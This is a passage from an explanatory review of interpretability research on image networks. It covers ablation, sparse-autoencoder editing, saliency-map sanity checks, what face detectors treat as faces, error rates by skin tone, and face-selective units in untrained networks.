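Only the correlations in the last two rows are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated, but six models are too few to show that. A correlation of −0.48 across six models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5. Most of the correlations in the first two rows are also close to the −0.5 found with the automated program across 835 models, so a moderate negative relationship seems more likely than none.

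The broad similarity judgements are about whether, for example, a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, while the fine-grained ones compare things as similar as two species of butterfly. On a second set of broad judgements, the correlations fell to between 0.6 and 0.71 and were no longer significant. One or two of the 27 correlations in the paper's main text would probably pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so this predictor needs testing on more models.

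Locality has stronger support. It measures how concentrated a feature's heatmap is, using the formula

H = (√n − S/L) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, S is the sum of their values and L is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a map of four pixels, √n is 2. If all the heat is in one pixel, S/L is 1 and H is 1. If two pixels share it equally, S/L is 1.41 and H is 0.59. If all four share it, S/L is 2 and H is 0. A concentrated feature gives people a definite thing to look at, whereas a diffuse one leaves them to guess what several large regions have in common.

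The link with localizability may come partly from using the same kind of heatmap for both measures. The link with plausibility is harder to explain this way because that score comes from written descriptions, although the heatmaps did determine where to crop the pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea in 2023 and found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. However, they compared units within each model, while Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models. A model with more concentrated features could be easier to understand on average even if concentration doesn't help identify its clearest features.

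DINOv3 is the most suggestive case. Its training encourages local features, and it scored 79.6 on localizability, compared with 71 for DINOv2. Colin and colleagues propose training other models for locality too, but a direct experiment is still needed to test whether this would make them easier to understand without making them less capable.

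## Does the network use the features that it represents?

A network may not use a feature, even if people can locate and describe it correctly. This is because training rewards correct outputs but doesn't necessarily remove information that the outputs don't need.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the network's score for "car" is the sum of their activations. Cars facing left give the activations (3, 1), and cars facing right give (1, 3). Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 2 or −2, so a researcher could tell from this layer which way each car faces. But the score is 4 in both cases. Replacing both activations with their average, 2, erases this information and still gives a score of 4.

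Ablating a single unit could mislead the researcher. Switching off unit 1 lowers the score for a left-facing car from 4 to 1, so the network uses the unit. If the researcher had named the unit "car facing left", they might wrongly conclude that the network relies on a car's direction to recognise it.

The same gap exists in brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on human vision which found that signals across much of the visual system revealed the category of what a person was looking at, but only some of those signals predicted how the person would categorise it.

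To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers can switch off units, edit SAE features, or alter the picture, for example by removing its colour or texture.

### Removing the units for ski resorts

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They took the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer, forced one at a time to zero without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four channels whose removal did the most damage responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered the accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. They then removed larger groups:

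| Channels removed | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers ranked the channels on training pictures and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so the result doesn't just reflect the pictures used for the ranking. The result for ski resorts was also typical of the other classes. When the researchers removed the 20 most important channels for each class in turn, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

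The 20 channels that matter most for ski resorts also help the network recognize other classes. Listing the top 20 channels for each of the 365 classes gives 7,300 entries drawn from only 512 channels, so the average channel is on about 14 lists. Bau and colleagues found that the channels that were most important to many classes also tended to match named concepts best.

The experiment establishes that the network uses these channels to recognise ski resorts. It is weaker evidence that the network uses *snow*, because the snow channel may also respond to other things. But the ranking did not depend on the channels' names, and it would be quite a coincidence if the channels whose removal did the most damage, out of 512, had names that suit ski resorts.

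### Does selectivity predict importance?

Morcos and colleagues found that more selective channels were not generally more important to the network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity for a class and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.43, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

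Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, even found that removing some selective units helped. In AlexNet, deleting one highly selective unit lowered the loss by 0.05%, while deleting a less selective one raised it by 0.29%. Both changes are tiny, and deleting a typical unit still did slight harm. The researchers tested only the five pictures per class that the network handled best, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

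Both studies measured a unit's importance mainly across all classes, which can hide severe damage to a single class. Suppose removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on the class that the unit is selective for, and raises it by 0.05 points on each of 999 others. Average accuracy still rises by (999 × 0.05 − 20) / 1,000, or about 0.03 points.

Kanda and colleagues examined 597 AlexNet units that were more selective than the median and whose removal reduced the overall loss. Removing one typically increased the loss on the category it was selective for and reduced the loss on the others. When they kept only 1,000 units of a layer, the network did best with a mix of selective and less selective units.

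Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) had already shown, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, that removing one channel can greatly reduce accuracy on single classes. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Removing more selective channels tended to lower overall accuracy less, but to lower accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

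Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will do badly by chance whatever the researchers remove. They therefore removed random directions from the same layer and again recorded the worst-hit class. Removing the real channels did more damage, so chance doesn't explain the result.

These studies also all measured selectivity only for a *class*. A perfect wheel detector could score low by this measure, because many classes have wheels. When Zhou and colleagues removed a wheel-detecting channel from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the three classes whose accuracy fell most were all objects with wheels as an important part. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test selectivity for features.

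Early layers may behave differently because a channel that responds to edges is useful for almost every class and selective for none, so removing it should do widespread damage. Results for later layers still conflict, since Kanda and colleagues found a negative correlation there and Morcos's team found none. Kanda's team suggest that differences in the networks' layouts or training could be responsible.

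### Why one ablation can mislead

Ablating one unit at a time can miss a feature's importance when several units carry the same information. Suppose two units each have an activation of 5 when the image contains wheels and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "car" if their sum is above 3. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 5, so the answer doesn't change. Removing both leaves a sum of 0, so the network no longer answers "car". Researchers who tested the units only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network didn't use wheels.

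The amount of redundancy depends partly on training. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half of one layer's channels during training. Removing any single channel from that layer after training then did much less damage to the class it affected most than it did without dropout. Fewer of the layer's channels also matched named concepts.

Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. The later layers were trained with that unit present, so they may fail when its removal gives them unfamiliar activations. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song.

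The effect of replacing a channel's activation also depends on the replacement value. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, setting a channel to its average activation harmed performance more than setting it to zero.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training instead of ablating channels, so the whole network could adapt. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selective channels. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% at a strong setting.

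The networks might have moved their selectivity from single channels into directions that combine several channels, so the researchers searched each layer for the most selective direction they could find. Selectivity had also fallen along these directions, but hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. This is unsurprising, because the last layers have to supply the information that the output needs to separate the classes.

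This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need highly selective channels, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. An ordinary network may have come to rely on these channels during training, so removing them could still reduce its accuracy, even if a network that never developed them performs well. The bed and ski-resort experiments concern networks that already have such channels.

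### Editing a feature and predicting the result

Researchers can also edit a direction found by an SAE. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so simply replacing them with an edited reconstruction would introduce other changes. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid this in six steps:

1. Encode a patch's activations x as SAE coefficients, and reconstruct them as x̂.
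2. Record the error, x − x̂.
3. Change the chosen feature's coefficient from z to z′.
4. Reconstruct the activations with the new coefficient.
5. Add the recorded error back.
6. Run the rest of the network and compare the outputs.

If d is the feature's direction, the edited activations are

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

Suppose the activations are (3.1, 2), the SAE reconstructs them as (3, 2), and a "blue feathers" feature has the direction (1, 0) and a coefficient of 2. Setting the coefficient to 0 changes the reconstruction to (1, 2). Adding back the error of (0.1, 0) gives (1.1, 2), so the edit removes only that feature's contribution. Other features or the error may still carry some information about the colour, so an unchanged output would not prove that the network ignores blue feathers.

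Suppressing the "blue feathers" feature in CLIP changed the prediction for a photograph of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In another experiment, Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2 throughout a picture. The labels for the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while those elsewhere hardly changed.

These edits are more informative than ablating an unnamed unit because researchers can use the feature's name to predict what should happen. Suppressing "blue feathers" should make the network switch to a bird that isn't blue, and it did. However, the evidence consists mostly of examples that the researchers found by exploring features by hand. In a stronger test, they would record the changes they expect for hundreds of birds before editing anything, and would also suppress unrelated features to see how often the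 label changes anyway.

The researchers also made the edits just before the transformer's last layer and took the labels from simple classifiers they had trained on the network's activations. The results therefore show that the last layer and the added classifiers use the feature, but not what the earlier layers do with it.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) raised one SAE feature at a time to a very high value in every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed across a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. A feature that moves all the probability evenly to n words scores 1/n. Of 12,000 features, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word.

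The network may use more than 11% of the features. A feature that moved all the probability evenly to 50 words would score 0.02 and fail, although it had completely changed the output. Joseph and colleagues suggest that other features may need to act together, or may represent things for which the vocabulary has no word. Some may have no real effect on the output. Unlike removing a feature, raising it to an extreme value shows what it *can* do to the output, and the network may never produce such a value from a real picture.

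### How attribution maps are computed

Ablating every unit or covering every part of a picture takes many runs of the network. Most attribution methods instead estimate the effects by working backwards from the output, often in a single pass. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several of the common ones, and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains layer-wise relevance propagation, the last in this table:

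| Method | What the map shows |
|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient on the way from a blank picture to the real one, multiplied by the pixel's total change |
| SmoothGrad | The average of the maps for several noisy copies of the picture |
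| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU step on the way back |
| Grad-CAM | The last convolutional layer's channel maps, added together with weights taken from their gradients |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | The score itself, divided among the units of each layer in turn |

For a score of 3x₁ + 4x₂, the gradient is (3, 4) for every picture. For the picture (2, 0), gradient × input is (6, 0), because the second pixel adds nothing to that picture's score.

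Gradients can miss a pixel's effect when the score levels off. Suppose the score equals a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the pixel is 2, the gradient is 0, which suggests that the pixel doesn't matter. But changing the pixel to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the pixel's change of 2 gives 1, which is the correct effect.

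Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 4, and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to its activation, the inputs receive 3 and 1. Transformers complicate this because they compute new attention weights for each picture. Some versions of LRP treat those weights as fixed, so their maps explain the output given where the network attended, but not why it attended there.

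### Comparing a trained network with a randomised one

A simple edge detector would outline a bird without any network, so a map that outlines the bird neatly does not by itself show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues therefore replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working down, and made the maps again. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change when the learned weights are destroyed.

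Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, so they can't explain what the network learned in training. In the integrated gradients maps, the bird's shape remained visible, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the trained network's map. Someone looking only at the shape could have mistaken the random network's map for a genuine explanation.

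Researchers still use this check. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that identifies crop diseases, using 40 pictures of apple crops. These are the correlations between the original maps and those made after randomising:

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last block of layers | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
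| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

This network can no longer identify diseases when its classifier is random, but its SmoothGrad maps look much the same. In the 2018 study, SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, so a method's result can depend on the network, the task and the version of the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some failures come from the choice of task rather than the attribution method.

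Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make a more damaging criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The check gives high scores to maps that change, so a method that drew a new random pattern every time would get an almost perfect score without explaining anything.

They also show that a good map should stay partly the same when the later layers' weights are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map would leave the lake blank in both cases. Some similarity is therefore reasonable in the first row of the *FedXCrop* table, where only the classifier was random, but with a similarity of 0.75, the map can reflect little of what the classifier had learned.

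The ranking changed when Binder and colleagues instead replaced parts of the picture with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the plain gradient, even though guided backpropagation fails the randomisation check. This may be because guided backpropagation finds the outlines of objects, and blurring those outlines disrupts the output whatever the network has learned about them.

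The check is therefore useful for detecting maps that don't depend on the network, but not for ranking the others. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism but still treats the very low similarity of some of its own maps as proof that they depend strongly on the learned weights, even though noise would score just as low.

Networks can also produce similar maps through different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes by which relevance travels back through the network, as well as the pixels where it ends up. This could distinguish trained networks from randomised ones even when their maps looked alike.

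### From a used unit to a mechanism

Even a perfect ablation shows only that a network uses a unit, not how the network works. Hu and colleagues divide the remaining work into five questions, which researchers may have to revisit several times. They warn that every answer depends partly on how the researchers took the measurement. The snow channel in the ski-resort network illustrates what answering each one would require.

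1. **Is this the right object of study?** The network might represent snow with a direction or a group of channels, and the "snow channel" might be only one part of it. Researchers could remove that channel and test whether the remaining ones still reveal which pictures contain snow.

2. **Does the network use it?** Bau's team answered this for the channel. To answer it for snow, researchers would have to change the information about snow while leaving the channel's other information alone.

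3. **What role does it play?** The channel might provide evidence for ski resorts, or it might rule out beaches and deserts. Removing it could make ski resorts harder to recognise in either case. But if its role is to rule out beaches, the network should start to mistake ski resorts for beaches in particular.

4. **How are the roles organised?** The network might need both snow and mountains, or either might be enough. Hu's team describe a similar problem in mice, whose brains hold a planned movement in both hemispheres. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it didn't. This suggested that each side could restore the other. Removing the snow and mountain channels separately and then together would be a comparable test.

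5. **What stays the same across networks?** If engineers train the network again from different random weights, snow may end up in another channel, or spread over several. The relationship between snow and ski resorts might survive even though the channel doesn't.

There is a little evidence on the fifth question. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random weights. They used three of the copies to train a simple classifier that takes the concepts a channel matched and predicts which of 365 scene classes removing the channel would damage most. On channels from the other two copies, the classifier was right 39% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. So the link between what a channel responds to and what the network uses it for carries over to new networks to some extent, but most of the classifier's predictions were still wrong.

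## What does a face detector treat as a face?

In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) describe an early face detector that could process 15 pictures a second on an ordinary computer of the time. Its features can be read directly, without ablations, because each is a simple sum. Modern detectors are learned networks that find many more faces, but it's much harder to say what they respond to.

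### A detector whose features can be read

The Viola-Jones detector examines a greyscale picture through a square window. The window is 24 by 24 pixels at its smallest, and the program slides and enlarges it to cover faces of different positions and sizes. In each window it computes rectangle features, which are mostly the total brightness of one rectangle minus that of its neighbour. The first feature that training selected compares a band across the eyes with a band across the upper cheeks. Here is a cut-down version with invented brightness values:

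```
eye band       70   40   45   65
               75   50   55   80     total 480
cheek band    105  110  115  110
              110  115  110  105     total 880
```

The difference is 880 − 480 = 400. To reduce the effect of lighting, the program divides this difference by the standard deviation of the window's brightness, which measures how much brightness varies from pixel to pixel. If the standard deviation is 25, the feature's value is 16. With a threshold of 10, the result counts as a vote for "face". A blank wall gives 0, but a dark shelf above a pale cupboard could easily give 16 too.

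One feature is not enough to detect a face, so a procedure called AdaBoost picks a few from the more than 180,000 possible rectangle features in a window, one at a time. It takes the feature that best separates faces from other windows, gives more weight to the examples that feature got wrong, and picks again. The detector then combines the chosen features in a weighted vote. The second feature AdaBoost selected compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

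The detector arranges these votes in a cascade of 38 stages. The first stage uses one feature, the second uses ten, and all 38 together use 6,061. A window that fails any stage is rejected without going through the rest, so the program spends little time on walls and sky. On a test set of 130 pictures, it computed an average of ten features per window.

Each stage can let through most of the windows that aren't faces. If each of the 38 stages keeps 99.8% of the faces and 70% of the other windows, the whole cascade keeps 0.998³⁸, or about 93%, of the faces and 0.7³⁸, or about 1.3 in a million, of the other windows. That would leave about 98 false alarms among the 75 million windows in the test pictures. At one setting, Viola and Jones's detector found 92.9% of the 507 faces with 95 false alarms.

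The first two features give a fair idea of what this detector treats as a face: dark eyes above lighter cheeks, on either side of a lighter nose. The rest are less informative. Features that AdaBoost chose late were wrong on 40–50% of the reweighted examples, so each was little better than chance on its own. A person can read all 6,061 features and still be unable to say why a particular window passed. However, the detector's decision about a window always depends only on the pixels inside it.

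### Thousands of candidate boxes

We can't be certain what a learned detector treats as a face. In *RetinaFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues trained a network that predicts a face score, a box and five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) for many positions and sizes in a single pass. For example, a network might place candidates on grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 positions, with two box sizes at each position, which makes 2 × (6,400 + 1,600 + 400) = 16,800 candidates. The program drops low-scoring candidates and, where several boxes overlap heavily, keeps only the highest-scoring one.

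An attribution map can explain an image classifier's single score for "car", but a face detector scores thousands of candidate boxes. Covering part of the picture can lower one candidate's score while a nearby candidate with a slightly different box takes its place, so the researcher has to decide which one to follow. A candidate's receptive field can also extend well beyond its box, so a face score might depend on a collar, shoulders or the rest of a crowd.

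In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020), the solution is to follow whichever candidate best matches the original detection. The method, D-RISE, extends the random masking of RISE to detectors: after each mask, it compares every new candidate with the original detection. For a detector that finds only faces, the comparison reduces to

match = overlap of the boxes × new face score

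where overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) that Network Dissection also uses. Suppose that hiding the mouth leaves two candidates. One overlaps the original box by 0.8 and has a score of 0.5, which gives 0.40. The other has an overlap of 0.5 and a score of 0.7, which gives 0.35. D-RISE uses the higher value, 0.40. If hiding some background instead leaves a match of 0.86, the mouth mattered more than the background. After about 5,000 random masks, the map shows which parts of the picture had to be visible for a good match.

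Petsiuk and colleagues applied D-RISE to detectors of everyday objects and found that the detectors often relied on context. The maps for skis highlighted the poles, and the maps for sinks highlighted the tap, even when it was outside the box. To test the method on a known cause, they also trained a detector on pictures in which they had added a blue dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and the map highlighted the dot.

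### Faces that the detector missed

A missed face is harder to explain because there is no detection to start from. D-RISE can still produce a map by using a box that a person has drawn. In one picture, a detector missed a backpack, but the map for the hand-drawn box highlighted the backpack's straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network had detected useful features, which were then lost at a later step, such as the removal of overlapping boxes. A map with no clear highlights would suggest that the network had never learned the necessary features.

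The first of these readings needs care because a map shows which regions raised the match score, not whether the score was high. The straps might have raised it only from 0.01 to 0.03, so the scores need checking too.

More recent methods also deal with missed objects. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) maps the regions that seem to have caused a miss. *LFA* (2026) uses the internal activations of a driving detector to flag pictures in which the detector has missed at least one object. This could be a useful warning, but it doesn't show why the object was missed.

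Attribution studies of face detectors seem to be rare. *FAME* (2026), for example, covers image classification and face recognition but not face detection. The closest evidence comes from networks that classify faces. In *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020) compared 20 networks of the same design, half first trained on ImageNet and half on a large collection of faces. The researchers then trained only the last layer of each network to recognize either the identity or the gender of people in 1,515 grey photographs. All 20 were more than 98% accurate, but the relevance maps for the face-trained networks put more weight on the eyes and nose, while those for the ImageNet-trained networks put more on outer features such as hair.

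To check the maps, Crawford and colleagues covered the pixels that one network's map ranked highest and tested another network on the covered images. In most cases, this hurt the second network's performance less when the two networks had different initial training than when they had the same. So two networks can be equally accurate on faces and rely on different parts of them. The same could well be true of two detectors, although detection is a different task. A detector that relied on hair, for example, would presumably do worse on people wearing hats.

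### Faces in electrical outlets

Researchers can also find out what a detector treats as a face by showing it things that look like faces but aren't. For *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton, Stent and colleagues collected five thousand pictures of objects in which people see a face, such as a coffee stain with two eyes and a smile. One annotator drew a box around each face, and the researchers removed pictures of real people and animals. They used 70% of the pictures for training and 30% for testing.

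The researchers tested two versions of RetinaFace, one built on a small network, MobileNet, and the other on the larger ResNet50. Both had been trained on WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 pictures with 393,703 human faces. They then trained copies further on different kinds of face, including some of the original pictures so that the networks would still detect human faces.

The score is average precision, which rewards a detector for finding faces and for ranking them above its false alarms. If a test has four faces, and the detector's three boxes, from most to least confident, are a hit, a false alarm and a hit, then precision is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second. The two missed faces count as 0, so average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 42%. Every score below is for finding face-like *objects*. Only the further training differs:

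| Further training on | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Face-like objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal faces and face-like objects | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The detector treats far fewer things as faces than a person does. Two dark spots above a curved line are usually not enough, and more training on human faces hardly changes that. A detector of human faces should ignore an electrical outlet, so this isn't a defect. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, got a similar result when they cropped the same collection's pictures to the face-like region. RetinaFace detected a face in 51 of 4,522 regions (1.1%). The rate was 2.5% for regions that the annotator thought looked human and 0.7% for the rest.

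ResNet50 scored 3.6 when trained on human faces, 15.4 when trained on animal faces and 27.1 when trained on face-like objects, so animals closed 50% of the gap between human faces and face-like objects. For MobileNet, they closed only 29%. Hamilton and colleagues therefore overstate the effect slightly when they write that training on animals closes about half the gap. Blurring the training pictures, adding noise to them or reducing them to outlines helped much less than adding animals.

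The scores don't show which internal features changed. The original network may already have had a signal for two eyes above a mouth in any material, but its final layers didn't use that signal unless skin or hair was also present. Or the new training may have created the signal. Retraining only the final layers would help test this. If the score still rose to around 34%, the earlier layers must already have contained most of the information needed.

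Hamilton and colleagues trained a network on both animals and face-like objects, then averaged its activations within each face's box and plotted them so that faces with similar activations lay close together. Animal faces and face-like objects tended to group together, away from human faces. This is consistent with the two sharing features, but the plot can't rule out other explanations. The network had just been trained on both, and the image collections differ in other ways, such as the many small faces in crowds in WIDER FACE.

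They also tried pictures of pure noise. A simple model predicts how often a face should turn up by chance. Divide a face into four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and let each of these parts appear at random, λ times per region on average. A region looks right if it contains its own part exactly once, which has probability λe^(−λ), and none of the other three, which has probability e^(−3λ). For all four regions, the probability is

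(λe^(−λ) · e^(−3λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

This is about 3 in a million at λ = 0.05, 72 in a million at λ = 0.25, and 0.1 in a million at λ = 1. It peaks at medium complexity because plain pictures have too few parts to form a face, and busy ones have too many in the wrong places. As the model predicts, 14 people reported the most faces in noise of medium complexity, and so did the further-trained detectors and the Viola-Jones detector, which only compares the brightness of rectangles. Since such different systems all show the peak, it is very little evidence of which features any one of them uses.

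Measuring a response to face-like objects also requires a control. Chen and colleagues ran YOLOv8, a general-purpose detector, on 400 of the face-like regions, and it reported a person in 6.25% of them. It also reported a person in 6.5% of background patches from the same photographs, so the first figure is not evidence of a response to faces. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, called 51% of the face-like regions human when the choices described kinds of face, but it also called 100% of patches of plain colour human.

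### Error rates by skin tone

The faces that a detector misses also reveal something about what it treats as a face. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, tested four detectors on 288 faces and compared accuracy across groups. They measured disparity as the standard deviation of the groups' accuracies. Across skin tones, disparity was 7.0 points for RetinaFace and between 5.9 and 8.4 for two of the other detectors.

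The test was small, so these figures are less alarming than they look. If the faces were divided evenly among the six skin tones, each group had 48. RetinaFace found about 83% of all the faces at this setting. At that rate, and with groups that small, chance alone would produce a disparity of about 5 points.

Some of the hand-drawn boxes were also too loose, which caused problems because a detection counts only if it overlaps the hand-drawn box enough. If a person draws a box of 12 by 14 pixels and the detector puts a tight one of 8 by 10 inside it, the overlap is 80 / 168 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, this counts as a miss even though the detector found the face. Mittal and colleagues think loose boxes lowered the scores for men in particular. Pose also affected detection. MTCNN, an older detector, found 66% of frontal faces and 36% of profiles.

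Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, have stronger evidence. One annotator labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of people in 16,256 images from WIDER FACE, about 71% of them White. The researchers trained a detector, YOLOv5, with one ethnic group left out at a time, kept the number of training images the same, and matched the difficulty of the test images across groups. These are the shares of faces it found, averaged over three training runs:

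| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

The detector found Black faces least often in every row. Leaving them out of training widened the gap with the average of the other groups to 7.5 points, compared with 4 to 5 points in the other two rows. But leaving out Asian or Indian faces didn't visibly reduce detection of those groups, so a lack of training examples can't be the whole explanation. Moussi and colleagues also removed every image with a heavily covered, very blurred or tiny face, so the results apply only to fairly easy pictures and don't show how the detector handles masks, scarves or dense crowds.

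Poor picture quality may widen the gaps. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley, Wei and colleagues added noise and other corruptions to photographs. Detectors generally made more errors on dimly lit photographs and on people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine. The same team found in *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) that commercial detectors were at least as biased as an academic one.

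There is little evidence of any kind for the darkest skin tones. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a trained classifier to sort the faces in several popular collections on a ten-step skin-tone scale, and none had many faces in the five darkest steps. How researchers measure skin tone also matters. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025), a study of facial expressions, compared two ways of computing skin tone from pixels and concluded that the more common one may overlook errors affecting darker-skinned people.

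### Would the absence of a skin-tone feature show that errors are equal?

A detector may treat people differently even if a thorough search finds no unit or direction that responds to skin tone. The eye-and-cheek feature, for example, has no access to colour, and nobody would name it "skin tone". But its value depends on the contrast between the eyes and the cheeks, which varies with skin and lighting.

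In the earlier example, the eye band had an average brightness of 60 and the cheeks 110, which gave a value of 16 against a threshold of 10. A darker face in the same light might have averages of 35 and 55, so the difference is 8 × 20 = 160. If the contrast across the whole window shrinks in proportion, the standard deviation falls from 25 to 10 and the value is still 16. But if a bright wall at the corners of the window keeps the standard deviation at 25, the value is 6.4, which is below the threshold, and the feature counts against a face. These numbers are invented, but they show how a detector can miss more dark-skinned people without representing skin tone.

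The search could also have missed the information, which might be spread over many units or absent from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Finding a skin-tone feature wouldn't prove that errors are unequal, because a network could use one to make errors more equal, for example by accepting a weaker contrast between eyes and cheeks when the skin is dark.

Researchers can only find out whether a detector's error rates are equal across groups by counting its errors on enough faces from each group, with similar lighting, pose and size. If the rates differ, the features the detector has learned may help explain why. For example, if researchers suspected that it missed faces because the contrast between eyes and cheeks was too low, they could increase that contrast in photographs of the missed faces, change nothing else, and count how many the detector then found.

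## What does a face-selective unit show?

A unit can respond more strongly to faces than to anything else even if its network has not learned about faces. Researchers have found such units in networks trained to recognise people, but also in networks trained only on objects and in untrained networks.

### Face-selective units in an untrained network

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet's filters random weights and showed the network 200 greyscale pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other classes (p < 0.001). On average across 100 random networks, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer met this criterion.

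A unit with no real preference passes one test at this threshold once in 1,000 times, so about 43,264 × 0.001 = 43 units would pass by chance, too few to explain the 250 found. The number of face-selective units expected by chance is even lower, because the test counts differences in both directions. Only about half of the 43 would favour faces, and those would also have to respond more to faces than to the other classes.

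However, a unit can pass this test with a weak preference. Baek and colleagues measure the strength of a preference with an index that differs from the selectivity formula introduced earlier:

index = (mean on faces − mean on other pictures) / typical standard deviation

With 200 pictures per class, an index of about 0.34 is enough to reach p < 0.001. If the activations follow a bell curve, a unit with that index responds more to a random face than to a random flower only 59% of the time. The average face-selective unit probably exceeded 59%, since its index was comparable to that of face-selective neurons in monkeys.

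How can random weights prefer faces at all? Suppose a picture has four regions, two above and two below. In a face, the upper two are dark (brightness 3) because of the eyes, and the lower two are bright (7) because of the cheeks. A unit has random weights of −0.4 and −0.1 on the upper regions, and 0.5 and 0.2 on the lower ones. Here is its activation for every way of placing two dark regions:

| Dark regions | Activation |
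|---|---|
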